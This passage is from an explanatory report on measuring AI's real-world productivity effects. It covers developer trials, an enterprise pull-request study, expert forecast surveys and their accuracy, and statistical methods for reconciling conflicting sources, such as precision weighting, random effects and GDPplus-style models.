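Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Their model has several stages, but a version with one stage and equal weights shows the idea:

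output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25 (1 − 1/0.25 = −3). If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. Doubling both would double output.

More releases don't guarantee more use. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, although barely in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be helping a great deal without affecting any app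 store.

#### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Ten months later, monthly pull requests per active developer had more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

Not all of this was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI tools, and removed changes that affected the whole company in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size is uncertain because adoption raised output by 42% on average in their basic model, but by only 14% and 18% in two other methods, and neither of those results was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue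 that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The company also gave AI unusually good conditions, with no spending limits and many new projects, so He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound rather than an industry average. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

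The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo their changes more often, which is reassuring, but that measure wouldn't include faults that surface later. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the faster coding but not the decline in review.

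The study also weakens the case for revenue as a measure of usefulness. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's revenue from this customer would have greatly overstated the company's gain, at least by the measure the company chose. Spending can grow faster than results for a while when managers push staff to use AI, or when they pay now for benefits they expect later.

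### Why use might lag behind test scores

Test scores have improved much faster than finished software output. This gap is hard to express as a number because there is no obvious amount of output to expect from a given improvement in scores. An eightfold increase in time horizon, for example, doesn't mean that a model should be eight times as useful. The gap has two main explanations.

One explanation is that AI's abilities are real but organisations are slow to use them. The company's engineers barely changed their output when the mandate arrived, gained about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled their output only after about nine months with the tools. Similarly, the large investments in office computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only once firms had reorganised work around them and taught people new skills. If AI follows this pattern, today's deployment data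 underestimate what existing models can do.

The other explanation is that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while real work often involves old code, unwritten rules and colleagues who disagree. The weak gains in older repositories fit this explanation, as does the finding that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for their size. If this explanation is right, firms that reorganise will still be disappointed, and better scores on similar tests won't help much.

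Both explanations predict a lot of new code and few new products, so more data of that kind won't settle the matter. Other observations could:

| Observation | If adoption is slow | If benchmarks exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms keep the same model for a year | Gains keep growing as people learn and reorganise | Gains level off early |
| Models attempt randomly chosen real tasks, and the people who need the work judge it | Success is close to benchmark results | Success is much lower, even with good instructions |
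| Firms add reviewers | Finished output rises | Reviewers mostly find more work to reject |
| Small new firms with no old code or approval process use AI | They ship far more products that people use | They ship little more, or products nobody wants |

The existing evidence suggests that the models' weakness at real work and slow organisations both play a part. Gains kept growing for nine months, which is hard to explain if the models were simply bad at real work. But many app developers work alone or in tiny teams, with few managers to slow them down, and their extra apps haven't found more users. Slow organisations are therefore an incomplete explanation too, unless the public just needs more time to discover the apps.

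Better models came out during the same nine months, which is a serious problem for the first explanation. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from the effect of new models by estimating how much output jumped after each release. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, a month they treated as having no launch. Its effect appeared to be as large as those of the real releases, though GPT-5 did come out that month, so the check was imperfect. The real releases also coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company, and He and colleagues concluded that their data couldn't separate the effects of practice and new models.

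A large company could run an experiment to test whether human review limits the gains from a newer model. It could randomly assign half its teams to the newest model and keep the rest on last year's, then give half the teams in each group extra reviewers. If the newer model increased finished work only on teams with extra reviewers, human review would be the bottleneck. If it made no difference even with extra reviewers, its higher benchmark scores would have meant little for that company's work. The experiment would have to last at least nine months, by which time both models would probably be out of date.

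## What self-reports and expert forecasts add

Researchers can survey people within days about how much they think AI helps them, whereas an experiment with review teams would take most of a year. But the survey answers are judgements, and how to check them depends on what they are about.

We can check what people say about their own work by timing them or examining their finished output. We can check claims about what AI can do today by testing current systems, provided everyone agrees on what counts as success. We can score forecasts only after their dates have passed, and we need to score many of them, because even a good forecaster will sometimes call an event unlikely and then see it happen.

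Even claims about current AI capabilities can be hard to settle. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The researchers could all try the same public models, so they probably disagreed mostly about how wide a "wide range" has to be. A list of tasks with a pass mark might resolve that disagreement, but polling more researchers wouldn't.

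### Reports of one's own work

The programmers Bengio and colleagues mention, who wrongly believed that AI was speeding them up, took part in a randomised trial by METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects. They had an average of five years' experience on these projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

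Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' later estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

Those models are now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. This time, AI reduced the time taken by 18% among returning developers and by 4% among new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

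Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the study difficult. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks they had to do without AI.

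Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save her 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 20%, but if she withholds those two tasks from a trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%. As AI improves, developers will withhold more of the tasks on which it helps most, so a trial like this could show no change in *uplift* (how much more work people get done with AI than without it) while uplift was rising quickly.

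METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall. One adjustment for the missing work gives 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose inputs that favour a high estimate. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", which sounds too certain given that both intervals include zero.

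#### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much the value of their work had increased, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

AI can increase speed and value by different amounts because it changes which tasks people choose. Suppose an analyst used to spend 40 hours a week on a report. With AI, she finishes the report and an elaborate dashboard in the same time. She would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it would have taken her another 80 hours. She is therefore three times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as the report, the value of her work has risen by only 10%.

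METR asked about value in three ways, and the answers were moderately correlated, which shows some consistency but doesn't show that the answers are right. METR reviewed seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public output from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was running at the time, and it found a slowdown. The two groups did different kinds of work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt respondents' recollections. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Their estimates may be more realistic because they know about the trial, or they may give it too much weight.

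The second trial probably underestimates how much AI speeds up work, because it lost developers who like AI too much to work without it. The survey probably overestimates the speedup, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, and AI enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply. The trial's estimates correspond to working about 1.04 to 1.22 times as fast, compared with 3 times in the survey. The true figure for these workers could be almost anywhere between 1.04 and 3.

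Respondents expect AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would test whether they can predict their own future answers. It also recommends asking managers, who may judge an employee's output more realistically, and suggests that AI companies use its questions in internal polls like Anthropic's.

### Who makes the forecasts

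The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

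Participants often give a range as well as a best guess. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a chart that shows only the median leaves out both.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI venues. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Staff at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at those venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ*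 that critics have underestimated how robust the method is.

Metaculus is a public website where people make forecasts and build a reputation for accuracy. It has more than one question about general AI, and the median forecasts listed on 26 July 2026 were four years apart. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, summarizes the site's forecasts as a 50% chance of AGI by 2031.

The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, recruited through X and a newsletter around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes most respondents as junior AI professionals who expect rapid progress.

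| Who answered | When | What would have to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| AI Digest's readers | About the start of 2025 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2030 |
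| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same as for LEAP's experts | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |

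In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so it is easy to misread as the year by which AGI is 50% likely. If we treat these medians as one person's view, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%), and it would reach 50% in about 2057.

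### How wording and definitions move the answer

AI Impacts and the AI Digest used the same definition at about the same time, yet their medians are 12 years apart, probably because they surveyed different groups of people. But the median answers to AI Impacts' own two questions are 56 years apart, and differences in profession or date can't explain that gap.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, they can presumably do every occupation too. The two dates should therefore be close. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, that they find hard to imagine a machine doing.

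The wording matters less if we compare answers to the same question over time. The median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The forecast for automating every occupation also moved earlier between 2023 and 2024, and the gap between the two forecasts shrank from 69 years to 56. The answers are clear evidence that researchers have come to expect AI to overtake humans sooner, but little evidence of the year in which it will happen.

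Readers can also misunderstand what a survey question asked. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would have answered 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after a reader pointed this out.

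Even the choice of average can affect how much opinion appears to have changed. AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

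RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers wrote about their worries in their own words. People sorted the thousands of responses by hand, and most of the concerns were more immediate and social than extinction. This is consistent with AI Impacts' figures, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about what AI is doing to schools.

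### How past forecasts turned out

The AI Digest survey asked its 421 participants what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
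| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were too low on cybersecurity and revenue, but too high on software engineering and public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave participants a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at $6.4 billion, but even someone who had started there and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

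Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. A common scoring method squares the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and averages the results, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But three related decisions by one company are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

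LEAP's experts have more clearly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, according to a note under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them.

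Murphy and colleagues also report a median forecast that AI will score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. OpenAI has since claimed a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the harder fourth tier. Epoch's corrections to the questions raised scores, but the forecast was still almost certainly too low.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked people to forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

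The experts' median forecast implies that horizons would double about every seven months from the start of the survey, the same rate as in METR's original paper. Later estimates were closer to four months, and at that rate the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Many experts may have been using an outdated trend, or they may have expected progress to slow.

Older forecasts show the same pattern. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both groups were more accurate than educated members of the public but underestimated AI progress.

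Researchers who work with AI every day have been surprised too. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR researcher called forecasts made on 14 January much too conservative just weeks after they were made. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher describes two consecutive sets of models that beat expectations, particularly on software tasks whose results are easy to check. However, forecasters whose predictions came true have less reason to write about them.

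#### Should we adjust for underestimates?

These results are a good reason to raise a typical expert's short-term benchmark forecast slightly, but they don't provide a reliable figure for how much. Forecasts from the AI Digest's more optimistic participants didn't consistently need the adjustment.

The case for revising long-term forecasts is weaker. One unexpectedly good model can beat forecasts on five benchmarks, so five underestimates may have a single cause. Forecasters can also underestimate test scores but overestimate how much those scores will matter. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. We therefore can't use their short-term results to judge whose long-term view is better.

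Scoring a forecast requires a reliable measure of what happened. The AI Digest couldn't settle its question about OpenAI's persuasion risk rating because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework. METR's shortage of long tasks could also distort the answer to LEAP's time-horizon question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel now also forecasts AI harm events and losses from cybercrime, and people will have to score those forecasts using incomplete records of harm.

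### What experts know that measurements miss

Experts can point out obstacles that no benchmark measures. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's personal forecast, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It lists possible causes of delay, such as models' inability to keep learning from experience and a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028. It gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming intelligent enough, because of regulation and the work of fitting it into organisations.

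A list of reasons like this is often more useful than the date, because other people can check each reason separately. Epoch AI read the explanations behind the poor Cybench forecasts and found that many forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, but the companies published them. Forecasters can now correct that belief instead of just adding 20 points to their next forecast.

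Experts may also know things their employers haven't published. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Staff could have known about such weaknesses well before outsiders did.

The surveys show little sign of this private knowledge, though. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of people in industry, academia and policy, and few were statistically significant. Insiders may know little that would change a forecast about 2030, or too few of those surveyed may work on the most advanced models. The leaders of AI companies do expect much faster progress than the panel does, but they also want to attract customers and investors.

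### Forecasts built on benchmark trends

The Astral Codex Ten forecast relies partly on METR's chart of time horizons, and the blogger would probably have given a later date if the chart had shown slower growth. An article that cites the chart and the forecast as two separate reasons to expect rapid progress would therefore count some of the same evidence twice. For anyone who has already seen the chart, the forecast can add support only through the blogger's other reasons.

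Changes in a forecast can also mislead, because they may reflect revisions to the model more than new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's model, which has used METR's time horizons, estimates when AI could fully automate coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the model's median estimate moved by roughly three to five years after April 2025, mostly because the team improved the model. New evidence about AI had a smaller effect.

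Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives an extreme example of sources agreeing because they share an origin. He asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question about extinction or a permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the AI researchers who answered the question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. The models' median also matches the one in AI Impacts' latest survey, but Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect published polls and other writing in their training data. Answers varied even less among newer models than among older ones, perhaps because newer models share more of that data.

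Surveys can create the same problem by showing everyone the same starting figure. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, but a later version of the source put the share at about 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A panelist who reached that number by expecting ninefold growth would have answered 37% if shown the newer figure. Researchers could measure this effect by showing the starting figure to only a random half of the panel.

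## How to reconcile sources that disagree

It is tempting to average two figures that disagree, or to keep the one that looks more trustworthy. But either choice can hide the reason for the gap, so it helps to ask these questions in order:

1. Do the sources measure the same target quantity?
2. Do they cover the same dates, populations and versions?
3. Could chance explain the gap that remains?
4. In which direction is each source probably biased?
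5. Do the sources share an origin that could make them wrong together?
6. Should the figures be combined, kept apart or left without an estimate?

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if two figures measure different things, there is no point in testing whether chance explains the gap between them.

### Do the sources measure the same thing?

AI companies mostly charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. In the September version of *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that token prices fell by about 9% a year when he compared each model only with its own earlier price, but by about 52% a year when he compared equally capable models. New models often offer more capability at an old price, which the first method doesn't capture. The 9% figure is the relevant one for a company that has to keep using a particular model, and the 52%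 figure for a company that can switch.

The price per token and the cost of a completed task can move in opposite directions. If the price per token falls by 40% but a new reasoning model uses 2.5 times as many tokens per task, each task costs 50% more. Zhu found that, over a seven-month window, the price per token fell at about 40% a year while the price per completed task rose at about 60% a year. The 95% interval for the per-task rate ran from a 36% fall to a fourfold rise, so Zhu treated only the gap between the two rates as established.

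The gap had already reversed when he used a 13-month window, and he withdrew the per-task result in a November revision. The intervals for all the per-task rates and gaps now include zero. The revision also lowered the estimated yearly fall in token prices to about 40% for equally capable models and 7% for unchanged ones. Price per token and price per task are still different target quantities, but the data don't show whether they have diverged.

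### Do the dates, populations and versions match?

Suppose one report finds that a company's use of AI grew by 60% from January 2025 to January 2026, and another finds that it grew by 90% from January 2025 to July 2026. The second report covers 18 months, so its annual rate is about 53%, slightly lower than the first. This conversion assumes steady growth. If the monthly figures are available, recalculating both rates for the months the reports have in common is better.

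A source can also change partway through a series. According to Zhu's revision, an apparent fall in AI prices in August 2026 came from a change of data source. The new wording of the Census Bureau's survey and the corrected FrontierMath problems caused similar breaks. A second source that didn't change at the same time can help identify such a break.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Every estimate has some random error, so two good sources will rarely give exactly the same number. If their typical errors are s₁ and s₂ and the correlation between the errors is r, the typical error of the gap between them is

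√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

A gap more than about twice this size would arise by chance about 5% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors and no bias.

Checking whether two margins of error overlap, as people often do, misses some real differences. For example, estimates of 1.0 and 1.6, each with a typical error of 0.2, have 95% intervals of about 0.6 to 1.4 and 1.2 to 2.0, which overlap. But if the errors are unrelated, the gap of 0.6 has a typical error of 0.28. The gap is 2.1 times its typical error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

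A gap between two sources is more surprising when their errors are correlated, because shared errors can't explain why the sources differ. For two estimates of the same kind, a gap of 0.4 is 1.4 times the typical error in the gap if their errors are unrelated, but 3.2 times if their errors correlate at 0.8.

This affected Zhu's September result. When he ignored the correlation between the price per token and the price per task, the interval for the gap between their rates included zero. Allowing for the correlation narrowed the interval slightly, to between 0.02 and 1.95 on a logarithmic scale, which excludes zero. A result that depends on so small a change is weak, even if the second method is better.

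### What the biases predict

If chance can't explain the gap, the next step is to write down how each source is likely to be wrong. The expected directions can show where the truth probably lies, even if nobody knows how large the biases are:

| Source with the higher figure | Source with the lower figure | Where the truth probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probably too high | Probably too low | Between the two figures |
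| Probably too high | Probably too high | Below the lower figure |
| Probably too low | Probably too low | Above the higher figure |
| Probably too low | Probably too high | Unclear: correcting the biases would widen the gap |

METR's survey of technical workers and its second trial of AI coding tools fit the first row. In cases that fit the last row, the sources may measure different quantities, or someone may have misjudged a bias. Lawlor and colleagues faced this problem with the blood-pressure studies, which they found had measured effects over different lengths of time.

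If two sources use the same records, as Our World in Data's chart and the AI Incident Database do, any disagreement between them must come from something other than the records, which leaves fewer possible causes to check.

### Combine, keep apart or abstain

It makes sense to combine figures that measure the same quantity and whose errors are mostly random and unrelated. If they measure different quantities, it's better to publish them separately with clear labels. If the plausible range is too wide to inform a decision, an analyst should not give an estimate.

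Particle physicists have faced these choices for decades, because many laboratories measure the same particles. The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) combines their results and explains why it leaves some out. For example, it may omit a measurement that has no stated error, rests on doubtful assumptions, depends on other results in the list, or has been replaced by a later result. When none of the measurements is entirely reliable, the group sometimes gives only a range that probably includes the true value.

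#### Weighting by precision

Suppose three studies estimate how many hours a week AI saves the staff of one company. They find 1.0 ± 0.2, 1.4 ± 0.2 and 1.9 ± 0.3 hours, where the number after ± is the typical error. *Inverse-variance weighting* gives each estimate a weight of one divided by its squared error:

weights = 1/0.2², 1/0.2² and 1/0.3² = 25, 25 and 11.1

average = (25 × 1.0 + 25 × 1.4 + 11.1 × 1.9) / 61.1 = 1.33 hours

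typical error = 1/√61.1 = 0.13 hours

This gives the smallest possible random error if the estimates are unbiased, their errors are unrelated and the stated errors are correct. But an error of 0.13 looks too small here, because the first and last studies are both more than 0.3 hours from the average.

The Particle Data Group checks for this by squaring each study's distance from the average, multiplying by its weight and adding up the results:

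25 × 0.33² + 25 × 0.07² + 11.1 × 0.57² = 6.5 (from unrounded distances)

The expected total is one less than the number of studies, or 2 here. A total of 6.5 or more would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The group then multiplies the error of the average by the square root of the ratio of the actual total to the expected total. That factor is √(6.5/2), or 1.8, so the result becomes 1.33 ± 0.23.

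The physicists reason that at least one laboratory has probably underestimated its error. They don't know which, so they assume that every laboratory did so by the same factor. This widens the error on the average without changing the average itself. If two equally precise measurements are far apart, the widened error is half the distance between them. If the mismatch is very large, the group may refuse to average the measurements, but it gives no fixed cut-off, so analysts have to use their judgement.

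#### When the true values differ

A *random-effects model* allows the true value to differ between studies. If the three studies had looked at different companies, AI might really have saved more time at some than at others. The model estimates this variation and adds it to each study's error before calculating the weights.

| Method | Average | Typical error | Weight of the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
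| Inverse-variance weighting | 1.33 hours | 0.13 | 18% |
| The same, with the error widened | 1.33 hours | 0.23 | 18% |
| Random effects | 1.39 hours | 0.24 | 27% |

In this example, a common version of the method estimates the real variation between companies at 0.34 hours. The third study gets more weight because its lower precision matters less when the companies differ. The ±0.24 applies to the average across similar companies, and the typical error for one new company would be larger, about 0.41 hours. Three studies are too few to estimate reliably how much companies vary.

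A random-effects model suits sources that sample different companies, countries or kinds of task. If the sources all measured the same thing and one team made a mistake, the extra variation has no useful meaning, and the analyst should look for the mistake.

### Why no formula repairs a shared bias

Now suppose all three studies asked workers how much time they had saved, and workers overstate this by half an hour. The true figures would be 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 hours, with an average of 0.83. The differences between the studies wouldn't change, so the check would still give 6.5 and the widened error would still be 0.23. A formula that uses only the estimates and their stated errors can't detect a mistake that shifts every estimate equally.

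An analyst who knows roughly how large the shared error could be can add it after averaging. If the workers' answers could all be off by 0.3 hours in the same direction, the typical error becomes √(0.23² + 0.3²), or 0.38. The Particle Data Group treats known shared errors in a similar way. But the 0.3 has to come from another source, such as a trial that timed some of the workers. Adding the shared error doesn't change the average, so anyone who knows that workers overstate their savings should adjust the average too.

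Widening error estimates works better in physics than it would for most AI data. The Particle Data Group writes that random errors in its data are often at least as large as systematic ones and usually easier to estimate. It also cites Taylor, who compared several formulas for inconsistent data and found that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of formula. Sometimes the outlier is wrong, but it isn't rare for the majority to be wrong, and no formula handles both cases well.

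### A hidden trend behind several measures

When sources produce figures month after month, it is possible to estimate a hidden trend and each source's errors together:

reading = true value + the source's bias + random error

As with the Epoch index, the readings alone can't determine the level, so estimating it requires an anchor, such as a source whose bias an audit has measured. Growth is easier to estimate, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels a constant bias, though not one that drifts, as in the incident counts.

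Economists use a similar model to measure the US economy. Total spending and total income should give the same figure for output, because whatever one person spends, somebody else receives. The two differ in practice because statisticians estimate them from different and imperfect data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Performance of GDPplus and Alternative Model-Based Measures of GDP* describes GDPplus, an estimate of output growth that combines the two. The bank has published GDPplus since November 2013.

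Aruoba, Diebold and colleagues (2014), in *Improving GDP Measurement*, treat true growth as a hidden quantity:

growth measured by spending = true growth + spending error

growth measured by income = true growth + income error

true growth = μ × (1 − ρ) + ρ × last quarter's true growth + a random shock

Here μ is average growth and ρ is how strongly growth carries over from one quarter to the next. The model has no separate bias term for spending or income. The two series averaged 3.03% and 3.02% growth a year, so a constant difference between them would have explained almost none of their disagreement, although both could still share a bias.

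A procedure called the Kalman filter predicts the quarter's growth from earlier quarters, then moves that prediction towards the two new readings. It moves the prediction further if the readings are usually accurate. Diebold (2014), in *The First Quarter US GDP Contraction*, stresses that GDPplus is therefore not simply a weighted average of spending and income. For example, the prediction from earlier quarters might be 2%, the spending reading 3% and the income reading 3.4%. If all three are equally uncertain and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is 2.8%, which is lower than both new readings.

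The errors in the two series that GDPplus combines are partly related, though. About a quarter of the underlying data overlaps, and statisticians use the same price index to remove inflation from both series. The errors may also depend on whether the economy is speeding up or slowing down. A model that allows for all this has six unknown variances and covariances, but two series provide only five equations for them. Many histories of true growth therefore fit the data equally well.

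Aruoba and colleagues tried two ways around this. In one, they assumed that the variance of true growth is 80% of the variance of growth measured by spending. In the other, they added the unemployment rate, whose errors are more likely to be unrelated to those in the output data because it comes from surveys of households, while most output data comes from businesses, and because it isn't adjusted with the price index. The model with unemployment implied a ratio of 82%, close to the assumed 80%. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on judgement, and the Philadelphia Fed notes that other assumptions about the errors lead to different estimates.

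Combining the series makes growth look steadier. With the 80% assumption, the correlation between growth in one quarter and the next is 0.64 in the combined series, compared with 0.33 in the spending series and 0.47 in the income series. The correlations are lower in the separate series because random errors make growth look more erratic than it is.

Measuring AI harm would benefit from an equivalent of the unemployment rate, such as a regular survey of victims to use alongside the news-based databases. However, Aruoba and colleagues had 52 years of quarterly data, while the AI Incident Database opened only in 2020. With such a short record, the result would depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about each source's errors.

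### When should several indicators raise an alarm?

Sometimes nobody needs a precise estimate, only a decision about whether to act. Imagine a regulator who wants to know each month whether AI-assisted fraud is surging. She has figures from banks, the police and a survey of victims. Each indicator detects 80% of real surges and gives a false alarm in 10% of normal months. If their errors are unrelated, she can choose between these rules:

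| Raise the alarm if | Surges detected | False alarms in normal months | Chance that an alarm is right, if 10% of months have a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator is high | 99.2% | 27.1% | 29% |
| At least two are high | 89.6% | 2.8% | 78% |
| All three are high | 51.2% | 0.1% | 98% |

The figures in the first row come from the chance that all three indicators miss a surge, which is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and the chance that none of them raises an alarm in a normal month, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The two-of-three rule detects more surges than any single indicator and raises fewer false alarms.

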